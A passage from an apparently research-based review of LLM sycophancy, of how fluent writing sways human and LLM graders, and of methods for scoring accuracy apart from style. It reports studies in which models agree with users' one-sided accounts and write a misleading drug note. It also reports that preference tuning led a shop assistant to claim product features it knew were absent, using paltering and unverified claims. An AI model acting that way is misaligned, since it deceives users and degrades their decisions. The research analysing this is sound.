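|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one about consciousness, where the factual answer is itself open to dispute.

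Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing whichever role the conversation gives it and that its underlying knowledge has not changed, so they advise against concluding that it has come to believe the story. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the internal signs switched back and forth as the speaker changed.

Fiction had a much weaker effect. When the user had earlier asked for a science-fiction story and the model had written one, the margin changed very little if the story was about a civilisation inside the sun, and somewhat more if it was about a conscious model. The margin changed more when the earlier conversation presented the model as a participant who had already made the claims.

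The team tested only a few conversations and did not establish what causes the change. They measured internal activity after the answer was in the prompt, so they could not easily check whether this activity influences what the model writes. Asking the question may itself have shifted the model's role. The scripts were also very unlike ordinary conversations about advice. Nobody in them described a quarrel with a colleague, so it remains to be tested whether a user's version of a private conflict has the same effect.

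### Agreement, obedience or continuation?

A model could accept Berg's account because its training rewarded agreement. According to *FIGS*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) linked sycophancy to ratings by people and by automatic preference models that favour agreement. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this, since participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Readers also tend to like fluent answers, but fluency would not explain this difference if the approving and disapproving replies were equally well written. Training a model on ratings like these could reward sycophancy, though the experiments did not include such training.

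Some cases look more like obedience. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* describes a user who claims that the drug Verzenio has bad side effects and asks for a note telling people to take abemaciclib instead. The model writes the note without mentioning that abemaciclib is the active ingredient in Verzenio. It may do so because its training rewarded completing tasks, whether or not the user would have welcomed the correction.

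A third possibility is that the model continues the text in the terms the prompt has already used. A prompt that describes Olsen as proud and secretive makes further sentences about her pride more likely, even if nobody rewarded the model for pleasing users. The results with Gemma fit this explanation, because scripted conversations changed its answers without any new training.

Researchers could test whether a model is favouring the user or just continuing the account it was given by presenting Berg's account twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model blames Olsen only when the user is Berg, it is favouring the user. If it blames her equally often in both cases, the account alone is enough to make it blame her. Researchers could also test whether the storytelling matters by reducing the account to a list of the same claims and accusations. If the model blames Olsen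 as often after reading the list, the narrative has no added effect, and the problem is that the model accepts unchecked claims in either form.

### When the user is the only witness

A model is often right to accept part of a user's account. Berg knows what he told the bank and whether Olsen informed him of her decision, and a model that refused to accept any of this could not help him. Because the model has no access to the bank's letters and most users who describe their day are telling the truth, a low rate of agreement does not prove good judgement.

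The user's verdict deserves less weight than the user's observations. Suppose that before hearing from Berg, a model should consider it equally likely that he was right or wrong. If people claim to be in the right 90% of the time when they are, and 80% of the time when they aren't, then his claim should change the probability only slightly:

P(right, given the claim) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

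A specific observation can justify a larger change. If Berg reports that the bank offered unusually good terms, the model can reasonably say that, on his account, Olsen gave up a valuable chance. It still shouldn't say she acted out of pride or that the loan would have saved the company, because he could not have witnessed either.

Some newer benchmarks distinguish justified agreement with the user from unjustified agreement. Sinha measures correction selectivity, which is how well a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. A model that accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 80% of incorrect ones is barely selective. One that accepts 60% and 10% is much better at telling them apart, even though it accepts fewer of both. *DLawBench* distinguishes between adopting a client's view based on what the client reported and inventing support for that view. Only the invented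 support is plainly a fault, because a lawyer has to start from the client's account.

### Reducing sycophancy

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by changing the training data, the prompt or the model's internal activity. According to *FIGS*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reduced it with a small amount of additional training on artificial examples. *Beacon* (2025), a benchmark built on 420 hand-picked pairs of prompts and responses, reports that introductory instructions tailored to each model's weaknesses reduced overt sycophancy but left some biases in place. It also reports that adjusting the models' internal activity suppressed the remaining biases without making the text less fluent. Fluency is a limited check, though, because a model can fluently contradict users who are right. Testing correction selectivity before and after the change would be more informative.

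*No Matter Who You Are*, published in October 2026, also changes models' internal activity. It targets addressivity, the way a text is oriented towards the person it addresses. It separately scores abandoned answers, emotional validation, indirect advice and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. This is useful because an intervention could make a model less flattering but still leave it working from the user's version of events, which a single sycophancy score might hide.

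The same month, Coirault (2026) reported in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* that researchers had made chatbots less likely to open with phrases such as "excellent question". Less praise may make a chatbot more pleasant to use, but the tone experiment suggests that it would do little to reduce the effect of the verdict itself.

Interventions on a model's internal activity also need testing at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could push a model's answers in opposite directions early and late in a conversation. A method that works on single questions might therefore fail or have the opposite effect after twenty turns.

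Another approach is to withhold which side the user is on. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, two models could send a dispute to a copy of themselves that was not told this. They mostly adopted the copy's verdict, which made their decisions similar to those of a model that was never told. This works well when the prompt contains both accounts. If Berg supplies only his own, the prompt still contains his selection of events and his description of Olsen after his name is removed. To judge the dispute, the copy would also need Olsen's account or the bank's records.

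## Do readers and automatic graders mistake good writing for accuracy?

When one account of why Corvin Lamps failed is clear and correct and another is muddled and wrong, a reader who prefers the first may be responding to its clarity or its accuracy. To test whether readers mistake good writing for accuracy, researchers need cases in which the better-written answer isn't also the more accurate one, such as the same claims in better and worse prose, or a polished answer with more errors than a plain one. Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison for friendliness and found that a warm tone didn't significantly change how right people felt after reading a verdict. Clarity, confidence and polish could still have an effect, and so could the reader's knowledge of the subject.

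### Experts compare a chatbot with physicians

Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) asked medical experts to compare ChatGPT's answers to patient questions with answers physicians had posted on Reddit. The questions were about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. Without knowing who had written which answer, the experts chose ChatGPT's as the most relevant in 63.3% of cases.

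| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (average score) | 3.91 | 2.76 |
| Clarity (average score) | 3.93 | 3.04 |
| Medical coherence (average score) | 3.89 | 3.08 |
| Answers that at least one expert called potentially dangerous | 26.7% | 60% |

Rigby and colleagues cite this study as evidence that good writing can hide an answer's factual errors. They give the 26.7% but omit the 60%, which appears in *AI* (2025), a patient guide from the Center for Endometriosis Care. The omitted figure reverses the argument because experts flagged the physicians' answers more than twice as often, so the answers they found clearer and kinder also worried them less.

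Neither percentage is the share of answers that really were dangerous. The more experts read an answer, the more likely it is that one of them will object. If n experts judge independently and each flags a share f of the answers, then:

Share flagged by at least one expert = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If three experts objected independently, for example, the published figures would mean that each flagged about 10% of ChatGPT's answers and 26% of the physicians'. Real experts often object to the same answers, so these estimates are rough, but a modest rate of objections from each expert can still produce a high total.

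The study also can't show why the experts preferred ChatGPT, because its answers differed from the physicians' in both content and wording. A physician replying on Reddit may have written two hurried lines and left out a warning. ChatGPT's prose may also have made the experts less inclined to see danger, in which case the 26.7% is too low. Researchers could check this by rewriting the physicians' replies in ChatGPT's style, leaving the medical content unchanged, and asking new experts to rate the danger again.

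### Does one good impression spread to every rating?

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a favourable impression of one quality raises ratings of others. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* shows how hard this effect is to rule out. Physicians scored answers by ChatGPT and by an expert panel for empathy, usefulness, correctness and potential harm, and ChatGPT scored significantly higher in all four categories. The largest gap was in empathy, where ChatGPT scored 4.49 and the experts 3.07. The physicians' impression of empathy could have raised their correctness ratings, but the scores would look the same if ChatGPT's answers really were better in every way.

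A test with newer models suggests that fluent writing does not completely sway raters. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to health questions from Reddit in ten domains. Replies from accounts tagged as physicians drew at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings in nine. GPT-5 did so in seven, falling short on empathy, references and, despite its fluency, recognising uncertainty.

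Experts can also catch errors in fluent text. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared chatbots' and physicians' answers to difficult medication questions from health professionals, mostly physicians. Evaluators found factually wrong information 3 to 8 times as often in the chatbots' answers. They also rated the quality of information in ChatGPT's answers markedly lower than in the physicians'. The questions were harder than those on Reddit, which may be enough to explain the different result. The evaluators were also looking for errors rather than just choosing a favourite.

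Patients usually lack that expertise and haven't been asked to look for errors. Even for physicians, according to the study, checking a chatbot's draft for errors could sometimes take longer than writing an answer from scratch. Whether readers catch a mistake therefore depends partly on whether they have the time and a reason to look for one.

### Training an assistant to satisfy buyers

If raters reward answers they can't check, preference tuning may teach a model to please them even when that makes its answers less accurate. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with an assistant in an imaginary online shop. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without caring whether it is true.

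In each scenario, a user wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant has more information. Liang and colleagues varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest of three products. The product had the feature in 1,200 scenarios and lacked it in 1,200, and in another 1,200 the assistant had no information about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning, which here rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. Another model classified the assistant's claims.

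| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After tuning, more than 80% of the assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as an increase of 48%. However, the assistant evidently became much worse at informing users.

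The assistant mainly learned to give good news, which is closer to sycophancy than to eloquence. "This television has 8K resolution" is no better written than "This television doesn't have 8K resolution", so the result shows a preference for welcome claims more clearly than a preference for good prose. Users also gave their ratings before they could discover the truth. Liang and some of the same colleagues had already proposed a remedy in January 2025, which was to train models on feedback given with simulated hindsight.

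### More claims, or less reliable ones?

An answer can become less accurate because it makes more claims, each as reliable as before, or because its claims become less reliable. The two causes are easy to separate in the shop because each answer concerns a single feature.

Take the scenarios in which the assistant knew that the feature was absent. Before tuning, it took a definite position in 73.7% of them and wrongly claimed that the feature was present in 11.8%, so 16% of its definite claims were wrong. After tuning, it took a definite position in 93.7%. If it had merely become more willing to commit itself, its false claims would have risen only slightly:

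Expected false claims = 93.7% × (11.8 / 73.7) = 15.0%

The actual figure was 67.9%. Making more claims therefore accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 56-point rise in false claims, and the rest comes from claims that contradicted information available to the assistant.

Liang and colleagues summarise the same change with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The V between the information the assistant had and the claim it made fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

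They also conclude that tuning increased deception more when the truth was unknown than when the assistant knew the feature was absent. That conclusion depends on how one compares the rates. The rate of false claims rose by 64 percentage points in the first case and 56 in the second, and the odds also rose more in the first. But as a ratio, the rate rose fourfold in the first case and nearly sixfold in the second.

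### An index of indifference to truth

A model that sincerely repeats a mistake differs from one that ignores its own information. To distinguish them, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it "believes". They ask it a multiple-choice question about a statement and use the probability it gives to the first token of the answer as its belief, p. Its explicit claim, y, is 1 if it calls the statement true and 0 if it calls it false. The bullshit index is based on the correlation between the two:

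Bullshit index = 1 − |r|

r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model calls true. An index near 0 means the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model gives four statements about a company probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The index depends on which ones it then calls true:

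| Statements the model calls true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The two it finds likely (0.9 and 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The two it finds unlikely (0.2 and 0.1) | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The likeliest and the least likely (0.9 and 0.1) | 0 | 1 |
| All except the least likely (0.9, 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The second row describes a consistent liar. Its index is as low as an honest model's because a liar has to track the truth in order to reverse it, and only the minus sign distinguishes the two. In the third row, the claims are unrelated to the beliefs, which matches Frankfurt's definition.

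The last row shows a weakness of the index. This model rejects the statement it finds least likely and accepts the others, so its claims follow the order of its beliefs. It just has a low threshold for calling a statement true, but the index scores this as partial indifference. If the model called all four statements true, the index would be undefined.

In the shop, tuning raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The tuned models also asserted claims more often, especially when their beliefs were weak, so part of the increase may come from a lower threshold for making claims. "Belief" here means the model's multiple-choice answer, which is another output of the same model, so the index strictly measures whether two ways of asking give consistent results. It is still useful because the multiple-choice answers changed less than the claims, which suggests that the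 tuned model could still produce the right information when asked in a different format.

### Which kinds of wording mislead buyers?

Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of misleading language. The examples here are about Corvin Lamps:

- Empty rhetoric sounds good but adds nothing, as in "Corvin Lamps wrote a luminous chapter in the history of lighting."
- Weasel words avoid a firm statement, as in "Many experts feel that management may have played some role."
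- Paltering uses a true statement to mislead, as in "The director turned down a loan five months before the company closed", with no mention of the lost customer.
- Unverified claims assert something without support, as in "The loan would have saved the company."

OpenAI's o3-mini decided which answers contained each kind. When people made the same judgments, they agreed only slightly more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18). The model matched the majority opinion in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of people agreed. But the cases with such high agreement are the easy ones, and the majority opinion is a weak standard when readers disagree this much.

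The table shows how much more often each kind of language appeared in the shop after tuning. The last two columns are regression estimates of how the buyer's outcome changes when one kind of language is present and the other three stay the same. Negative numbers mean worse decisions.

| Kind of language | Reported increase | Effect on buyer before tuning | Effect after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
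| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric, the category closest to fine writing, did not measurably harm buyers. Unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, did harm them, and paltering became almost twice as harmful after tuning. However, the regression compares different answers, not the same answer with and without paltering. The link between paltering and harm is also partly built into the label, because a grader calls a true statement paltering only if it judges the statement misleading.

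The increases were much smaller outside the shop. They ranged from 7.9% to 9.9% on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products, and from 4.1% to 9.8% on political questions. The shop may be an extreme case, since the user hopes for one particular answer and can't verify it. Liang and colleagues measured the effects of tuning on two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, so the effects may differ in size in current assistants.

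Prompts can produce the same kinds of language without further training. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. A misleading answer is therefore poor evidence about a model's training unless researchers know what the prompt asked for.

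Weasel words are the most doubtful of the four categories. They appeared in 36% to 83% of answers to questions of political opinion, depending on the model, and in up to 91% of answers about conspiracy theories. One published example is the statement that studies suggest a product "may" help in "some" cases. That wording may be evasive in an advertisement, but it could be exactly right in a summary of a drug trial. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models make such summaries worse by removing this kind of caution. A measure that penalises every hedge will favour confident answers, whether or not the evidence justifies them.

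### When the text stays the same and the author changes

LLM judges now do much of the rating in this research, and developers can also use them as raters in preference tuning. The judges' preferences can therefore distort both the measurements and the models. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) list three biases documented in earlier research: judges react to the order of the answers, prefer longer ones, and favour models from their own family. Researchers can test for a length preference by adding sentences that repeat what an answer already says. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding length, because the content hasn't changed.

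Haverals and Martin changed even less, keeping the text the same and varying only its supposed author. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story 99 times in different styles. In the story, a man boards a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets advice about his clothes. They chose 30 versions and had GPT-4 write its own versions from a plain account of the story and a short instruction, such as to retell it as science fiction.

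They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version fitted the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw the correct labels, and others saw swapped labels that attributed GPT-4's text to Queneau. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define bias as the difference between the last two rows:

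Bias in people = 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points

Bias in models = 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 percentage points

By this measure, the models' bias was 2.5 times as large as the people's. The figures combine the penalty for the "AI" label with the advantage of the "human" one. When the labels were correct, GPT-4's versions lost 7.5 points among people and 19.6 points among models, compared with no labels at all. Evaluators also judged the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on who had supposedly written it.

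The original labels named Queneau, so the judges may have been responding to a famous name. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with two other pairs of labels. One pair described the author as "an award-winning AI" or "a human", and the other used "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias was about as large both times, and it remained when they set the temperature to 0. They did not repeat these checks with people, so Queneau's reputation may still explain part of the result for human judges.

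In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 stories and judged every model's stories. The bias was 25.8 percentage points, so it isn't limited to GPT-4's writing. The first study's experiments ended in June 2025, and newer judges may react differently.

Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed a prejudice against artificial creativity during training, including from the preferences used to tune them, and that they amplify it. The experiments show a larger bias in the models tested than in the people tested, but finding its source would require comparing base models with their tuned versions. A simpler explanation is that tuned models treat everything in a prompt as relevant, even an irrelevant label. Labels without any prestige, such as "by a writer from Leeds" and "by a writer from York", would help test this. If these also changed the models' choices, the problem would be broader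 than a prejudice against AI.

Because the task concerned style, the results can't show that labels affect judgements of truth. But Haverals and Martin cite other experiments in which readers found identical articles less trustworthy when they were labelled as machine-written, and arguments less convincing when they knew a model had written them. Such reactions can be reasonable, since a newspaper's record is evidence about whether its next article is accurate. That record doesn't help readers judge whether a passage imitates Cockney well, so the shift in the style experiment is easier to call a mistake.

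Readers don't always give lower ratings to text they suspect a machine wrote. Rigby and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aharoni in which people compared moral passages written by humans and by a language model. Participants identified the model's passages more often than chance but still rated them higher in quality. An explicit label may therefore affect readers differently than their own suspicion does.

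### When preferring clear writing makes sense

Good organisation often helps readers. Claims in a well-ordered paragraph are easier to find and check, and a patient who misunderstands a correct answer may be no safer than one who receives a wrong answer. If two answers contain the same true claims, a rater is not wrong to prefer the clearer one. The preference is a mistake only if the rater also concludes that the clearer answer is more likely to be true, and even this can be reasonable when the writer is a person.

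Suppose that 60% of the answers on a medical forum are correct. People who know the subject explain it well, so 80% of the correct answers are clear, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. A clear answer then deserves more trust than an average one:

P(correct, given clear) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

Now suppose that a model is also correct 60% of the time, but writes clearly in 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong:

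P(correct, given clear) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.60

Clear answers are now no more likely to be accurate than unclear ones. A reader who learned to trust clear explanations from people would overestimate this model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, even if they judged the clarity of its prose correctly. For real models, the link between clarity and accuracy may be weaker than it is for people but still exist. In the endometriosis study, for example, experts considered the clearer set of answers dangerous less often.

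Clear writing could make falsehoods easier to notice. To test this, researchers could write a clear and a muddled account of the failure of Corvin Lamps, both falsely stating that the bank had offered the loan without interest. They would then give readers the bank's letter and ask them to find any errors. Readers of the clear account should find the false statement more often if clear prose helps them check, and less often if it makes them more trusting. Without the letter, readers could judge the statement only by how plausible it sounds.

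## How can eloquence and accuracy be scored separately?

An overall grade mixes an answer's accuracy with its writing quality, and good writing can sway both human graders and LLM judges. Researchers can separate the two by checking claims one at a time, comparing different wordings of the same facts, correcting ratings statistically, having different graders score style and substance, or penalising unjustified confidence. Each method has limitations, and most can miss an invented cause.

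### Checking an answer claim by claim

A grader who sees one bare statement at a time has little style to respond to. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split long answers into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check as true or false by themselves. The score is the share of claims that a chosen source supports:

Precision = supported claims / all claims

FActScore tested its method on model-written biographies of 183 people. A model listed the claims in each biography, human annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Scoring whole sentences would have been less precise, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An automatic version estimated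 the systems' scores with an error of less than 2%.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies but often don't for explanations of why a company failed, because people can reasonably disagree about causes and some facts matter far more than others.

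SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google searches and so isn't limited to Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, checks that it is relevant, writes a search query, runs the search and decides whether the results support the claim. A claim such as "She declined it in June" needs rewriting because nobody can check it without knowing who "she" is and what she declined. Because each claim goes through all these steps, an answer with hundreds of claims requires many model calls and searches.

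Models usually split answers into claims faithfully. In a hand check for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 409 of 410 claims matched the original answer, and three were missing. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers about animal health, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, mostly minor ones that barely affected the scores.

But a faithful split can still distort the score. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that two programs that divide the same text into different numbers of claims will give it different scores. Suppose an answer has one true sentence and one false one. If a program gets four claims from the true sentence and one from the false one, precision is 80%. If it gets two from each, precision is 50%. There may be no ideal size for a claim, since *CREDENCE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which the best size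 depended on the program that checked the claims.

Newer methods are meant to keep more of the context. *TriQua* (2026) attaches each qualifier to the fact it modifies, which could stop "The drug worked in young patients over 26 weeks" from turning into "The drug worked". *ElementCheck* (2026) checks complex sentences in more detail than simple ones.

### Six true claims or fifteen?

Suppose a researcher checks two answers about the closure of Corvin Lamps against the company's full records. The long answer makes 20 claims, and the records support 15 of them, so its precision is 75%. The short answer makes 6 claims, all supported, so its precision is 100%, even though the long answer contains more than twice as much correct information. If only precision counted, a model could get a perfect score with a single true claim, such as that the company made lamps. Min and colleagues acknowledge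 this problem and leave coverage to future work.

One solution is to decide how many supported claims, K, a complete answer should contain. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formula for recall, and the F1 score then combines recall with precision:

Recall at K = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The choice of K can reverse the result:

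| K | Long answer (15 of 20) | Short answer (6 of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

*FactAlign* (2024) uses a K of 100 and, following SAFE, asks models for as many details and examples as possible. That K suits such a request, but it would penalise a good answer when the user wanted only three sentences.

Recall at K also gives equal credit for every supported claim, so ten facts about lampshades could make up for leaving out the lost customer. Scoring answers against a list of the facts a good answer needs avoids this. *VeriFact* (2025) provides such lists for 1,096 prompts, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) accounts for each fact's importance when measuring coverage.

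### When every claim is true but the explanation isn't

Suppose the short answer reads: "Ruth Olsen became director in January. In March the company lost its largest customer, the source of 40% of its sales. In June she turned down a bank loan. Because of that decision, the company closed in November, owing €300,000."

A program might split this into claims about the appointment, the loss of the customer, the customer's share of sales, the refusal, the closure and the debt. The records support all six. The only unsupported part is "because of that decision", which none of the six claims includes.

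Even if the program keeps the causal link as a seventh claim, the checker may accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that checkers tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence covered only some of those parts. Here the records confirm that Olsen refused the loan and that the company closed, so a careless checker could easily accept the whole claim.

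A text can also imply a cause through the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model then wrote a smooth new version in which the events happened in the wrong order. In one example, Mike is violent, and then Amy breaks up with him and goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing before the violence, so the outing seems to provoke it.

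They then measured how often an evaluator scored a random accurate summary above a random misleading one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. FActScore succeeded 50.5% of the time, and the best of the 17 evaluators, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, only 64.2%. FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini here, so splitting the text probably removed clues that the model could have used. Newer models may do better.

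Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore checks the order of events as well as the facts, and it outperformed the other claim-based methods by more than 8%. But it wouldn't catch the mistake about Corvin Lamps, where the events are in the right order and only the causal link is unsupported. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a more promising technique, in which the checker rechecks each small claim alongside the full statement. The full statement includes the word "because", so the checker can at least test whether anything supports the causal link.

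### Writing each answer four ways

Crossed rewriting measures how much style affects the grade, whereas claim checking tries to remove style before grading. Researchers write each answer in four versions: plain and true, vivid and true, plain and false, and vivid and false. For example, the plain, true version might say that Corvin Lamps lost its largest customer and 40% of its sales in March. The vivid, true version might say that the customer walked away and took 40% of the company's sales with it. The false versions change the figure to 10%.

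Suppose that graders give these average ratings out of 10:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 3 |
| Vivid | 8 | 6 |

The effect of each quality is the average difference it makes:

Effect of style = [(8 − 6) + (6 − 3)] / 2 = 2.5

Effect of truth = [(6 − 3) + (8 − 6)] / 2 = 2.5

Style and truth each add 2.5 points to the rating, so a vivid false statement gets the same rating as a plain true one. If the graders were rating only accuracy, style should have no effect.

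Vivid writing adds 3 points to the false answer but only 2 to the true one, another difference that the averages hide. Vividness might help falsehoods more, or the true answer might have less room to improve because its rating is already close to 10. Researchers would need many answers to tell which explanation is right. Each grader should also see only one version of an answer, since seeing two would reveal what had changed.

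Cheng and colleagues used a similar design when they combined warm and neutral tones with approving and disapproving verdicts. The results are reliable only if the rewriting leaves the facts unchanged. To check this, researchers can split both versions into claims and test whether each claim follows from the other version. A claim in the plain version that doesn't follow from the vivid one has been omitted, and a claim in the vivid version that doesn't follow from the plain one has been added. Researchers should also compare names, numbers, hedges, negations and causal words. People who don't know the purpose of the study should then look for differences in what the versions imply. For example, they might object that "walked away" suggests a quarrel when the records show only that the customer didn't renew its contract.

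Automatically protecting names and numbers is not enough to ensure accuracy. In *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI*, Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026) replaced details such as order numbers with placeholders, had models write customer-service replies in an empathetic or formal style, and then restored the details. This preserved more of the verified details than changing the style alone, but the share preserved "remains modest". Even a perfect version of this method would miss an invented motive, because a model can invent one without adding a name or number.

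Rewriting can also change whether an answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses rewriting to stop features such as length and hedging from revealing which answers in a benchmark are true. Its instructions require the false answers to be longer than the true ones and to contain negations and hedges. One of the model answers concerns the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. The answer labelled false says that imaging has never revealed truly idle brain regions, which contradicts the myth and is roughly correct. A grader who rated it highly would therefore appear to have accepted a false answer.

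Crossed rewriting works well for testing word choice and rhythm but less well for plot, and some kinds of storytelling can't be tested with it at all. Adding a detail such as a trembling hand, a begging employee or a proud director also adds a claim, so the two versions no longer have the same facts.

### Correcting rankings for length and formatting

Public rankings of models rely on too many votes for anyone to rewrite every answer. They often use a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired comparisons, much as chess ratings do. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, has added terms for length and formatting. In simplified form, with P as the probability that model A's answer beats model B's:

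log(P / (1 − P)) = (θ_A − θ_B) + β₁ × difference in length + β₂ × difference in formatting

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models, and the β values measure how much voters favour longer answers or more headings, lists and bold text. The program estimates all of them together from the votes.

Suppose A beats B in 65% of votes and the answers have the same formatting. The left side of the equation is then log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. If A's greater length accounts for 0.40, the difference in strength is only 0.22. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win about 55% of the time:

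P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.22)) = 0.55

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, compares models with a fixed opponent and reports a length-controlled win rate. This rate estimates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long.

The correction works only for features that someone has measured. Suppose A and B are equally accurate and write answers of the same length, but A writes more vividly, which adds 0.5 to the left side of the equation. With no term for vividness, the statistical model attributes the 0.5 to A's strength and predicts that A will win 62% of the time. Adding a narrativity score would help only to the extent that it measures what voters respond to. If vivid answers also tend to be long, the model may attribute part of their appeal to length and then penalize long answers that aren't vivid.

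Correcting for length can also penalize completeness. An answer that considers three possible causes of a bankruptcy is usually longer than one that blames only the director. If voters prefer the longer answer because it is more complete, the correction may wrongly treat part of that preference as bias. The corrected score still measures voters' preferences rather than accuracy.

### One grader for style, another for substance

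Another method gives each quality its own grader, with written instructions about what to ignore. Anand and colleagues, for example, told their fluency grader not to penalise false claims and their relevance grader not to consider grammar or elegance, though neither grader scored truth. Such instructions may not work completely. On a five-point scale, the relevance grader rated ordinary assistants' texts 0.74 points higher than texts from the same models with the AI-like style removed, but a person who rated 20 such pairs found no average difference.

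*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) separates the graders more thoroughly. Its 866 questions test whether models can answer as someone writing between 1831 and 1930 might have. An answer can be right without sounding authentic to the period, or the reverse.

Two small classifiers score only the style. One estimates when a text was written, and the other whether a person or a model wrote it. The benchmark compares the results with those for genuine passages of similar date and length. On test passages, the authorship classifier was right 88% of the time.

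For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the substance. It compares the model's answer with a known correct one, without being told which is which, and considers only factual accuracy and relevance. The model's answer passes if the judge prefers it or declares a tie. Underwood and colleagues measured two kinds of error:

- The judge failed to reject 2.7% of answers known to be wrong.
- It would wrongly reject an estimated 4.2% of valid answers. This estimate comes from comparisons between two correct answers, in which the judge should have declared a tie. It chose a winner in about 8.4% of them, and in real grading only half of these mistakes would count against the model.

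If 90% of a model's answers were valid, these errors would lower its expected score slightly:

0.90 × 0.958 + 0.10 × 0.027 = 86.5%

The error rates are lower than they would be for questions in general, because Underwood and colleagues had already moved any question on which the judge missed more than 25% of wrong answers to another scoring method. They also left out wrong answers whose only fault was style. The test therefore doesn't show whether a wrong answer is more likely to pass when it is well written. Giving the judge plain and vivid versions of the same wrong answers would show this.

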